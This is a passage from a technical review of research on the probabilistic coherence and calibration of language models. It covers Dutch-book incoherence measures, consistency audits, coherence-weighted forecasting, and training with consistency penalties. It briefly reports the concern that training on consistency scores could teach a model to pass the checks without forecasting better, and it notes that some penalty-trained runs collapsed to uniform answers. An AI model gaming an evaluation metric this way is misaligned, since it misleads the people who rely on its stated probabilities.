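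The eighth pair, Jev on the encyclopedia entries, failed the pilot's screening rule, so Kato collected no further data for it. Its pilot bound was 0, and a rougher estimate of its incoherence, 0.0128, fell just below the threshold of 0.013. The seven positive results therefore come only from pairs that passed this screen, and Jev's calibration on the encyclopedia entries remains untested.

Simpler bets found most of the provable error. In a secondary comparison, using stakes that did not depend on the answers gave bounds within 0.01 of the preregistered ones for all seven pairs, so for these predictors, comparing average answers was nearly as informative as the full method. The study includes only one predictor of each type, so it can't explain why some were more coherent than others. It also assumes that the listed topics cover every item.

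### Two audits of Jev

TypeSafe describes Jev as calibrated, but its documentation advises users not to expect answers to separate questions to satisfy arithmetic identities. Kato points out that these statements need not conflict, since answers can be calibrated per value and still be incoherent on every item. Two September 2026 preprints, written within two weeks of Jev's announcement, measured how incoherent its answers are.

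Li and colleagues gave Jev 160 items, each with three possible labels. In 100 of them, Jev had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other 60 were biomedical research questions, each with a passage that supported a positive, negative or inconclusive answer. Over 480 pairs of a statement and its negation, the sum of Jev's two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. The researchers asked every question twice to measure random variation, and estimated that the average difference for a coherent system with the same variation would have been only 0.013.

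These violations do not average out. When asked separately about the three labels, Jev gave probabilities that summed to 1.14 on average and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Exactly one label applies to each item, so a third of the single-label statements are true, whichever labels are correct. Jev's average probability for the statements was 0.380, which is 0.047 too high. We can therefore tell from its incoherent answers, without knowing the correct labels, that Jev is miscalibrated on these items.

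When Jev instead chooses among the three labels in a single question, its probabilities always sum to 1, so a calibration test that used only this format would miss the excess. The probabilities for the same label differed by 0.091 on average between the two formats. Rescaling the three separate answers to sum to 1 did not bring them closer to the single-question answers, as the average difference became 0.096.

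Qwen3.8-27B, whose two readouts disagreed in the same study, was less coherent than Jev with either one. Its first-token probabilities for a statement and its negation summed to 0.264 less than 1 on average, and in 196 of the 480 pairs the model in effect answered "no" to both. Its written probabilities summed to 0.054 more than 1 on average. Confidence could have explained Jev's advantage, because answers near 0 or 1 leave less room for a violation, so the researchers compared the 253 pairs in which both systems gave the statement similar probabilities. In these pairs, Jev's sums were off by 0.028, against 0.257 for Qwen's first-token probabilities.

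Some of Jev's incoherence may come from sensitivity to wording. "The label is not X" and "the label is either Y or Z" describe the same event here, yet Jev's probabilities for them differed by 0.060 on average. That is nearly as much as its probabilities for a statement and its negation missed summing to 1. The study did not test ordinary paraphrases, so it can't separate the effect of negation from the effect of changing the words. It also covers only one version of Jev and 160 items.

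*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) tested what happens when an application breaks a decision into steps. It used 2,500 inputs from three data sets: factual questions (TREC), requests to a virtual assistant (CLINC150) and voice commands (MASSIVE). For each input, Jev and Laya, an open-weight decision model, chose a broad category, chose a specific label directly, and chose a specific label assuming each category in turn was correct.

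A category's probability should equal the sum of its labels' probabilities. Joy measured disagreement between the two by total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities agree and 1 when they have no overlap. Joy also calculated each label's probability by multiplying its category's probability by the label's probability within that category. Under the probability axioms, this should give the same result as asking for the label's probability directly.

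| Data set | Jev: disagreement | Jev: accuracy, direct and rebuilt | Laya: disagreement | Laya: accuracy, direct and rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 0.219 | 72.2%, 60.4% | 0.424 | 28.8%, 34.4% |
| CLINC150 | 0.349 | 91.0%, 68.1% | 0.587 | 23.1%, 44.4% |
| MASSIVE | 0.257 | 83.3%, 66.9% | 0.689 | 23.8%, 33.0% |

Jev's direct answers were better than its rebuilt ones, while Laya's were worse. The disagreement between direct and rebuilt answers does not show which to use, and Joy needed the labels to find out. Higher accuracy also did not always mean better calibration. On MASSIVE, rebuilding raised Laya's accuracy by 9.2 percentage points, but its calibration error rose from 0.046 to 0.124.

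Joy also checked for random variation on 90 of the inputs. Repeating an identical request changed Jev's direct answers by an average total variation of 0.016 to 0.042, depending on the data set. Reordering the options changed them by 0.062 to 0.168. This change was largest on TREC, where option order could therefore explain a good part of the disagreement.

Some of the disagreement may come from different readings of the category names. For the request "can you help me pay my electricity bill", Jev gave the correct label, "pay_bill", a probability of 1.000. The data set files that label under banking, but when asked for the category, Jev favoured "utility" and gave banking a probability of 0. If Jev applied "utility" to electricity companies, both answers are sensible, and the mismatch comes from the meaning of the question, not from Jev's confidence. Joy limits the conclusion to these particular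 questions because the instructions, the options and their number all changed together. Consistency checks assume that we know which proposition each answer is about, and a check can fail because that assumption is wrong.

### Correcting one forecaster with another

A developer who already trusts one forecaster can use a disagreement to correct another. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, preprint, January 2026) gives the example of two forecasters who predict whether an investment will double in value. The stronger one says 10% half the time and 70% the other half, an average of 40%. The weaker one always says 50%. If the weaker one is calibrated, half the investments double, so the stronger forecaster's average is too low.

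The correction changes the forecasts as little as possible while making them agree with the trusted forecaster. If we measure the change by squared distance, 10% becomes 20% and 70% becomes 80%. If half of all the investments double, this improves the average Brier score by exactly 0.01, no matter how many of those investments are in each group. If only 40% double, the trusted forecaster was wrong, and the same correction worsens the score by 0.01.

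Kong and colleagues call two forecasters mutually calibrated if some possible outcomes would make both calibrated. They prove that a correction can guarantee an improvement without labels exactly when the forecasters are not mutually calibrated. If they are, the stronger forecaster may already be right, and any change could make it worse. Kato similarly proves that when a model has no trusted partner, any change to its answers to a single uncertain question could worsen their Brier score.

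Kong and colleagues tested language models with about 8 billion parameters, from three families, on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The stronger forecaster was the version trained to follow instructions, and the trusted one was the base model before that training. The correction reduced the stronger model's calibration error by more than 40% on common benchmarks and largely preserved its accuracy. The base models were not perfectly calibrated, and the guarantee weakens as the trusted forecaster's calibration error grows. Kong and colleagues chose base models because earlier studies had compared their predictions with known answers and found them less accurate but better calibrated.

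## Whether more coherent language models are more accurate

Every incoherent set of reports has a more accurate alternative, but this does not show whether coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate than incoherent ones. Careful forecasters might be both more coherent and more accurate, or coherence and accuracy might be mostly unrelated. Researchers have to measure both in the same people or models to find out.

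### Human judges and early language models

Psychologists first studied the link between coherence and accuracy in people. George Wright and colleagues examined coherence, calibration and expertise together in 1994. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Christopher Karvetski and colleagues collected several related probabilities from each forecaster, then combined the forecasts, giving less weight to forecasters whose answers were less coherent. Suppose Ann gives rain 0.8 and no rain 0.2, while Ben gives rain 0.4 and no rain 0.9, which add up to 1.3. The plain average for rain is 0.6, but a coherence-weighted average would be closer to Ann's 0.8.

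Giving more weight to people whose probability judgments are more coherent has improved group forecasts of sports results, economic figures and US presidential elections. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* describes a later experiment that also tried "coherentization", replacing each person's answers with a coherent set. Neither method needs a record of past forecasts. But a dogmatic person whose judgments are coherent would get full weight, so coherence weighting helps only if incoherent people also tend to be inaccurate.

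Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig doubted in 2016 that incoherence harms people. They could be right even if coherence weighting works, because incoherence could be a sign of poor judgment without causing it.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, put similar questions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models. They used 24 pairs of events, such as rainy weather and cold weather on a random day in England in 2025. They asked about each event and combination separately, then put the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

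P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

The models' answers showed the same pattern as people's. Sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms averaged near zero, while sums with more added terms were too high. The larger model in each family produced sums closer to zero, but no model was perfectly coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation that psychologists developed for people. On this account, a judge has coherent underlying probabilities, estimates each one from a few samples, and adjusts the estimate towards 0.5. If an event has underlying probability θ, the average report is (Nθ + β)/(N + 2β), where N is the number of samples and β is the strength of the adjustment. With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.4 for A, 0.3 for "B and not A" and 0.7 for "A or B". The average reports are then 0.42, 0.34 and 0.66. The first two should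 add up to the third, but they exceed it by 0.10.

If the underlying probabilities are correct, this pull can improve accuracy. The fraction of eight samples in which A occurs has an expected squared error of 0.4 × 0.6/8 = 0.030 as an estimate of 0.4. Pulling the estimate towards the middle lowers this to about 0.020, because it reduces random sampling error by more than the bias it adds. The same pull therefore makes the reports incoherent on average while reducing the expected error of each one. Zhu and Griffiths caution that coherent judgments are not necessarily more accurate.

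### Forecasts with known outcomes

Paleka and colleagues measured both coherence and accuracy in language models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and o1-preview. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All the questions were about events after the models' training data ended, and the researchers knew the outcomes.

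GPT-4o then wrote logically related questions. Given one question P, it wrote the negation or a paraphrase. Given two questions P and Q, it wrote "P and Q", "P or Q", or "Q, given P". Random pairs produce strange questions, such as whether SpaceX will reach a certain value if Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%, so a model rated how relevant the questions were to each other, and the researchers kept the highest-rated combinations. Another model call rejected sets that lacked the intended logical relation, since a badly written negation could make a coherent forecaster look incoherent. Each forecaster answered every question separately.

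Paleka and colleagues score a set of answers by the profit a trader could guarantee. The forecaster's probabilities are opening prices, which the trader can move. Moving a price from p to p′ earns the trader ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it does not.

Suppose a model gives 0.7 to a question and 0.4 to a paraphrase of it. The trader moves both prices to 0.555:

- If the answer is yes, the trader loses 0.232 on the first question and gains 0.327 on the second.
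- If the answer is no, the trader gains 0.394 on the first question and loses 0.299 on the second.

The profit is about 0.095 either way, and no other price guarantees more. Because payoffs are logarithmic, an inconsistency of a given size allows a larger profit when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. For example, answers of 0.5 and 0.6 to a question and its negation miss the required sum of 1 by 0.1 and allow a profit of about 0.010. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 miss it by the same amount but allow a profit of about 0.057.

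For each of ten checks, the researchers then calculated the correlation between forecasters' average guaranteed profits and their Brier scores. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(P) × P(Q given P) = P(P and Q) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
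| Law of total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional-probability check correlated most strongly with accuracy, while the sign of the correlation for the negation check depended on the set of questions. With a different measure, based on how far the answers strayed from what random sampling error could explain, the combined correlations were 0.85 and 0.66.

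These correlations are based on at most 15 forecasters, some of which are the same model with and without a prompt to reason first. The researchers also left out forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Stronger models may be better at both forecasting and staying consistent. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores. The combined consistency score correlated somewhat more strongly with Brier scores, but with so few forecasters the difference could easily be due to chance.

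Some checks are also easy to pass. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes the checks for negation, paraphrase and the law of total probability. By contrast, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks on the forecasting-site questions.

### Removing the arbitrage

If inconsistency caused the errors, removing it should improve the forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a program, ArbitrageForecaster. Given a question, it writes related questions and gets GPT-4o-mini's probabilities for all of them. It then finds the consistent probabilities that a trader exploiting the inconsistency would move them to, and reports the new one for the original question. In the paraphrase example, it would report 0.555 instead of 0.7.

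One round of adjustment may still leave the answers inconsistent. For example, if a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to its paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase, the program uses the second answer to adjust the first to about 0.55, and the third to adjust the second to about 0.65. The adjusted answers still disagree, so the researchers repeated the process up to four times. The table shows the results on news questions after four rounds or, for total probability, after four successive adjustments with new related questions.

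| Adjusted for | Profit on that check, before and after | Average profit over all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036, 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013, 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036, 0.003 and 0.013, 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Total probability | 0.015, 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each adjustment improved consistency on the check it targeted, but not all of them improved accuracy. Adjusting for negation, either alone or together with paraphrase, made the Brier score worse. The other two adjustments improved it slightly.

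Adjusting for negation also made answers less consistent on another check. The failure rate fell from 43% to 9% on negation, but rose from 20% to 65% on the check that compares "P and Q" with P and Q separately. For example, suppose a model gives A 0.3 and "A and B" 0.2, which are consistent with each other, but gives "not A" 0.8 and "not both A and B" 0.5. Reconciling each answer with its negation changes A to about 0.25 and "A and B" to about 0.33. Each negation pair now sums to 1, but "A and B" is now rated more probable than A.

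The worse Brier scores are compatible with the dominance theorems. Those theorems guarantee a better total score for a whole set of related answers, whereas ArbitrageForecaster keeps only the answer to the original question. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.8 and "not A" a probability of 0.4. The adjusted probability of A is 0.71. If A is true, the adjustment improves the answer about "not A" but worsens the answer about A. Averaging a good direct answer with a poor answer to the negated question can therefore lower accuracy on the questions people asked.

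Paleka and colleagues warn that training on these consistency scores could similarly teach a model to pass the checks without forecasting any better.

### A test with exact answers

Forecasting outcomes are noisy. If a model gave 0.7 to something that did not happen, it may still have given the right probability. Potash avoided this by writing problems whose correct probabilities can be calculated. The test was motivated by Scientist AI, a proposed system that would average over unobserved explanations, and it checks the law of total probability in four families of problems:

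- **Source:** one to three sources with known track records report on a claim. The latent statement is whether one of the sources is careful or careless.
- **Diagnostic:** an engineer's inspection log describes a faulty machine. The latent statement is which of three faults is present.
- **Causal:** a table of counts shows, for example, how well batteries lasted under slow and fast charging. The model has to allow for the production line each battery came from.
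- **HoVer:** sources report on the parts of a complex factual claim from the HoVer data set. Potash replaced all the names with invented ones, so that models could not answer from memory. The latent statement is whether one part of the claim is true, or whether a source is reliable.

The source, diagnostic and HoVer problems come in two versions. One states every probability, and the other uses phrases such as "usually" and "most sources".

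In one source problem, a textile plant may close by the end of the year. Given all the records, the probability that a particular newspaper is careful is 0.258. The probability that the plant will close is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. A model had to give each of these numbers in a separate call, without seeing its other answers.

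Potash measured the gap, or residual, between the model's direct answer and the answer rebuilt from its parts in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, 50% is 0, and a change from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%. If the parts give 0.307 and the model directly answers 0.40, the residual is 0.41. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

A residual can be an accident of wording. Potash therefore asked some questions in three ways: "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". If the residuals for one problem are 0.3, 0 and −0.3, the answers are unstable, but they don't disagree in any fixed direction. If all three are 0.3, rewording does not remove the disagreement. Potash estimated the variance due to wording, s², from the spread within each set of three, then calculated

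(persistent residual)² = average of (mean residual over three wordings)² − s²/3.

Subtracting s²/3 removes the noise that remains after averaging three answers.

| Model | Mean residual | Rewording noise | Persistent residual | Mean error | Rank correlation of residual and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
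| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

All columns except the last are in log-odds, and "mean error" is the average distance between the model's direct answer and the correct probability. The columns average over different sets of problems in different ways, so they are useful for comparing models but not columns.

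The two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, differed from their own rebuilt answers by less than two percentage points on average. The more coherent models were mostly more accurate, but Gemini had a much larger mean error than GLM despite having the same mean residual. More of Gemini's incoherence seemed to persist across wordings, although the estimates rest on 83 cases and their 95% intervals overlap. If GLM's incoherence is mostly noise, averaging several wordings would reduce it.

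The difficulty came mainly from the HoVer problems and from verbal descriptions of uncertainty. When a source or diagnostic problem gave every probability, every model's mean residual was at most 0.055. On the verbal HoVer problems, the mean residual reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

More reasoning did not seem to make answers more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 reasoning tokens per answer and DeepSeek about 16,900. When Potash compared different wordings of the same problem, the wording that led to more reasoning did not produce more coherent answers.

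In one problem about batteries, a consistency check caught a mistake by DeepSeek. Of 300 batteries, 196 were charged slowly, and 132 of those kept most of their capacity. Most of the slowly charged batteries came from an older production line, which did better under slow charging than the newer one. DeepSeek was asked for the probability that a randomly chosen battery would keep most of its capacity if charged slowly. It answered 0.6735, which is 132/196, but its answers about the two production lines, both correct, implied 0.605. It had reported the success rate among the slowly charged batteries without adjusting for which production line they came from.

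### Why large residuals go with large errors

The last column of the table compares problems within each model. A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, and equals 1 when they are identical. In all seven models, problems with larger residuals tended to have larger errors. Mean errors were 2.2 to 4.8 times larger on problems with residuals above 0.5 than on problems with residuals of at most 0.1.

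Part of this relationship is arithmetic. In log-odds, the residual is the distance between the direct answer and the rebuilt answer, so it can't exceed the sum of their distances from the truth:

residual ≤ error of the direct answer + error of the rebuilt answer.

If the residual is 1, at least one of the two errors must be 0.5 or more in size. Even random errors would therefore produce a correlation between the size of the residual and the size of the direct error. If the two errors were independent and followed the same bell curve centred on zero, the ordinary correlation would be about 0.46. Potash's rank correlations are a slightly different statistic, but this shows that a value around 0.5 need not reflect anything deep about the models. Errors that the direct and rebuilt answers share would lower the figure, because they cancel when we subtract one answer from the other.

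Some of the correlation may also come from mixing easy and hard problems. Across the seven models, direct answers had an average error of 0.09 when the problem stated every probability and 0.69 when it used words, and residuals were usually larger in the verbal versions. A developer could still use large residuals to decide which answers to review, since the inequality holds whatever the cause.

A small residual gives much less information, because both answers may share a mistake. In the textile plant problem, suppose a model wrongly gives the newspaper a 0.8 probability of being careful but gets everything else right. Its parts imply 0.8 × 0.114 + 0.2 × 0.374 = 0.166. If it also answers 0.166 directly, the residual is 0, but the error is about 0.80 in log-odds, since the correct answer is 0.307. In Potash's results, even the problems with residuals of at most 0.1 had mean errors between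 0.21 and 0.41, depending on the model. Some of that error comes from the verbal problems, where a model may reasonably take "usually" to mean a different number than Potash intended.

We also can't tell from a large residual which answer to trust. When the residual was above 0.5, Gemini's rebuilt answer was closer to the truth on 64% of problems, but Haiku's was closer on only 28%. Across all problems, the rebuilt answer was closer less than half the time for every model.

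### Errors on single questions and calibration over many

Potash's "error" is the distance between each answer and the correct probability for that problem, which is different from calibration error. Forecaster X, for example, always gave rain a probability of 0.3 and was calibrated. If the correct probability was 0.1 on half the days and 0.5 on the other half, every report was off by 0.2.

If a model's answer to each problem is close to the correct probability, the model will be well calibrated over many problems. Its average answer in any large group of problems will be close to how often the event happens in that group, apart from chance variation. Potash's most accurate models should therefore be reasonably well calibrated on similar problems, but a larger mean error does not show that a model is miscalibrated.

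Paleka and colleagues measured forecasting accuracy by the Brier score. A more consistent model could have a better Brier score only because it better separates events that happen from events that don't, so the correlation between consistency and accuracy doesn't show whether more consistent models are better calibrated.

### Fifteen models and the stock market

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) compared newer models on next-day stock returns. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, such as "the return falls in the lowest range" or "the return falls in one of the two middle ranges". For each of 100 stock-date pairs, 15 models received the previous 60 daily returns and answered one question about each event, each in a separate session.

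L(p) measures incoherence as the guaranteed Dutch book profit per unit staked. It also equals the distance from the answers to the nearest coherent set, where distance is the largest change to any single answer. For example, if a model gives 0.6 to both a statement and its negation, lowering each answer by 0.1 makes them coherent, so L(p) is 0.1.

The average ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B's answers therefore needed only tiny corrections to become coherent, while at least one of Mistral's typically had to change by about 0.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but ranking the models by Brier score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by coherence, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

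Accuracy may have varied so little because tomorrow's return is hard to predict. Suppose the four ranges have probabilities of 0.15, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.15. A forecaster who always reported the correct probabilities for the 14 events would have an expected Brier score of about 0.203, the best possible without further information. Models can therefore differ very little in accuracy even when the rank correlation between coherence and accuracy is high. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 had a statistically clear difference in coherence, but only 32 had one in accuracy.

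Some models' training data may also have included the later returns. A model that had memorized them would be both accurate and coherent, so memorization could explain part of the correlation. This is less of a concern for GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released before the test period began.

Coherence also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Adding the sentence "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent, and so did adding a relevant news headline. The largest increases in incoherence came from a note expressing optimism and one giving the requester's gut feeling of around 70%. Since 95% of the model's answers were identical on all five runs, random variation was not the main problem in this experiment.

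GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared when it was given all 14 questions in one prompt instead of separately. It had the same 60 stock returns in both formats, so the improvement came from seeing the questions together, not from extra information about the stock. An evaluator who compares one model's answers to separate prompts with another's answers to a single list could therefore mistake a difference in format for a difference between the models.

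### Larger models and token probabilities

Studies of written probabilities mostly found that stronger models were more coherent. Token probabilities can show the opposite pattern. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. For a statement such as "A Golden Retriever is a dog", they took the model's probability for the last word. They then increased it according to how many other words could plausibly have come next, because a true completion may get a low probability just because many other completions are plausible.

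One test used implications. If a golden retriever is a dog, it is also a mammal, so the adjusted probability for "mammal" should be at least as high as the one for "dog". The share of examples that passed fell from 79.7% for the smallest Gemma model to 45.2% for the largest, from 68.7% to 50.0% for Llama, and from 82.8% to 64.1% for Qwen. All the models did badly on negation, with pass rates between about 16% and 23%.

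The implication test does not quite measure coherence. Richardson and colleagues treat the two completions as independent events with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and calculate the probability that the implication holds as 1 − p₁(1 − p₂). An example passes if the result is above 0.75, its value when both probabilities are 0.5. An example with probabilities of 0.3 for "dog" and 0.2 for "mammal" passes with 0.76, even though it violates monotonicity. If both probabilities are 0.5, monotonicity holds, but the example fails because the result is exactly 0.75.

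The decline with size is not just a product of this formula. On average, the general word's adjusted probability was 0.17 higher than the specific word's in the smallest Gemma model and 0.24 lower in the largest. One possible reason is that people who write "A Golden Retriever is a" usually continue with "dog", even though "mammal" is also true. A model that predicts text more accurately would then favour the specific word more strongly. Richardson and colleagues caution against concluding that larger models reason worse. Their results concern how likely a word is to come next, and a model could rank "dog" above "mammal" as the next word but still give the correct order when asked how probable each claim is.

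## What training for consistency changes, and what training on outcomes changes

A developer can penalize a model during training for inconsistent answers without using labels. But a great many models would avoid the penalty, including ones that forecast badly.

### What a consistency penalty leaves open

Suppose a weather model answers questions about rain, wind and their combinations for many towns, and its only training signal is the Dutch book score L(p). The score is 0 if the model gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25 in every town and on every day. It is also 0 if the model always gives rain 0.7 and wind 0.4, as the measure Q did earlier, or if it is always certain of both. Any fixed probability measure gets a score of 0, because the score does not depend on the actual weather.

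Training for consistency adjusts weights that affect all the answers at once, and it can end at any coherent set of answers, including one far less accurate than the original. Moving incoherent answers to the nearest coherent set would lower their total squared error whatever the outcomes (accuracy dominance), but training may end at a different set. Some other signal has to determine which coherent answers the model gives.

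### Why predicting text leaves inconsistencies

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) shows that a model can predict text perfectly and still be inconsistent. Suppose two writers each produce half of a corpus. One always asserts a claim and uses a formal style 60% of the time, while the other always denies it and uses a formal style 40% of the time. The best prediction is then that a formal text will assert the claim with probability 0.6 and an informal one with probability 0.4. A user who asks about the claim in both styles gets both numbers. Buying a bet on the claim at 0.4 and selling the same bet at 0.6 earns 0.2 whether or not the claim is true.

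More data would not remove this difference, because both numbers are correct predictions of the text. Dragonevskiy argues that a model that answers questions should ignore the user's choice of style, because it is no evidence about the claim. This is in reply to the objection that the difference is reasonable because style is evidence about the author.

### Self-training in an artificial language

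In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) ran an early experiment on training for coherence, using small language models trained from scratch on an artificial language. Its sentences state only that one of 200 objects comes before or after another. Fifteen simulated authors wrote the texts for each model. Each author was consistent, but they disagreed with one another about parts of the order.

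The models still became inconsistent. *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, an earlier study of such models, found that their beliefs follow the share of votes for each sentence. Majority votes can conflict even when every voter is consistent. For example, if three authors rank three objects in the orders abc, bca and cab, then two put a before b, two put b before c, and two put c before a.

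Betz and Richardson then had each model train on its own writing for 300 steps. The model wrote texts starting from statements it strongly believed, and a filter kept sentences from the highest-scoring texts. For every ten of these sentences, the researchers added four from the original corpus, which provided a second training signal. Self-training reduced violations of the multiplication rule for conditional probabilities and made the answers depend less on the order of the premises. The complement rule already held before self-training, probably because the model filled a gap with either "before" or "after", so the two probabilities came from a single choice.

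Transitivity violations fell too, but that test requires more than the probability axioms do, as Betz and Richardson acknowledge. The probability that a comes before c must be at least the product of the probabilities that a comes before b and that b comes before c. For the three authors above, the shares are 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3. They fail the test because 1/3 is less than 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, even though shares of authors are always coherent.

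The earlier study found that the models' beliefs became more informative as well as more coherent, so the models did not gain coherence by moving their probabilities to 0.5. But an informative belief can still be false, and these tests compare the answers with one another and with the rules of ordering, not with a true order of the objects.

The researchers also taught the models a new fact that contradicted their beliefs. Models that continued self-training accepted the fact and stayed about as coherent as before, while models trained on the fact alone accepted it but became highly incoherent.

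### Training a model on its own later answers

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, trained models to satisfy a constraint on how probabilities change over time. They asked a model to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly within one text, so each answer became part of the context for the next. Its probabilities should then form a martingale, meaning their expected future values equal their current ones. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.6. If answering A would raise this to 0.7, any other answer must lower it to 0.45 on average, because 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.6.

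The open model Llama-3.1-8B violated this constraint at first. Its average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues trained the model, without labels, to match its own later predictions from the start. They reduced the drift further by putting one or five sampled answers to the question in the prompt before the sequence began.

Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of what the original model achieved when asked directly. The effect on calibration error was mixed:

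| Questions | Original model, asked directly | Trained model, one sampled answer | Trained model, five sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyMMLU | 0.246 | 0.123 | 0.157 |
| AI2-ARC | 0.125 | 0.194 | 0.085 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.067 |

With five sampled answers, the trained model was better calibrated than the original model on all three sets, but with one sampled answer it was worse on two of them. Part of the improvement came from the prompt. On TinyMMLU, the untrained model with five sampled answers had an error of 0.128, lower than the trained model's 0.157.

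Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property does not guarantee calibration. A model that is certain of option A for every question satisfies the property, because its predictions never drift, but it is usually wrong. Their training may have avoided this extreme because it began with a model that already answered most questions correctly and used the model's own predictions as targets.

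### Penalizing Dutch books

Dragonevskiy goes further and proposes that a model understands a set of words to the degree that a bettor who can combine only a few related claims cannot guarantee a profit against it. By this definition, the earlier system that swapped "rain" and "wind" understands both words as well as the original did. The definition covers only the inferences between claims and not their connection to the world, as Dragonevskiy accepts, so "coherence" is a less misleading name than "understanding".

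The same preprint tests the idea by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts with known answers. Some runs added a penalty equal to a bettor's guaranteed profit on pairs consisting of either a claim and its negation or the same claim in two question formats. The first three rows below come from this experiment. Incoherence is the median guaranteed profit per unit staked on negation pairs, and the last column shows accuracy on questions that chain several comparisons.

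| Training signal | Incoherence | Accuracy on facts | Accuracy on chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 55.3% | 72.0% |
| Known answers | 0.331 | 86.2% | 95.0% |
| Known answers and penalty | 0.003 | 78.9% | 70.4% |
| Known answers, second experiment | 0.282 | 83.2% | 94.0% |
| Known answers, penalty and Brier score | 0.0015 | 84.8% | 91.4% |

Training on facts alone made the model more accurate but less coherent. Adding the penalty almost eliminated incoherence on negation pairs, but two of the four runs collapsed. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse: the model either gave 0.5 to everything or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but not with the facts. Answering 0.5 to everything incurs no penalty because the penalty only covers pairs, but it would fail the earlier test with three labels.

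The second experiment added a Brier term, the squared error of the probabilities for claims with known answers. Eight of ten runs were then stable, and accuracy on facts was slightly higher than without the penalty. The Brier term may not fully explain these results, since these runs also used a smaller consistency penalty and kept the saved version that did best on a validation set.

In a further comparison, the Brier term without the penalty reduced incoherence on negation pairs from 0.282 to 0.118. This makes sense because training a claim's probability towards 1 and its negation's towards 0 also moves their sum towards 1. The Brier term alone did not improve agreement between the two question formats, but adding the penalty reduced the average profit there from 0.137 to 0.041.

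These results measure accuracy, not calibration error, and a model can be coherent simply because it is highly confident. Before this training, the larger Qwen2.5-7B was already almost perfectly coherent on many of the tests, but it was also nearly certain about most answers. Probabilities of 1 and 0 sum to 1 whether or not the certainty is justified. The work has one author and no outside peer review, though coherence also improved without a loss of accuracy on facts in a smaller replication on Phi-3.5-mini.

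### Rewarding the right probability

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for correct answers and ignores its stated confidence. A confident mistake then gets the same reward as a cautious one, so calibration can get worse while accuracy improves, as Sarfati and colleagues point out.

A proper scoring rule rewards the stated probability too. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, asked a model for its best guess and a probability q that the guess was right. The score is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right guess and −q² for a wrong one, so higher is better. If the guess is right with probability c, the expected score is

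c(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − c)q² = c² − (q − c)²,

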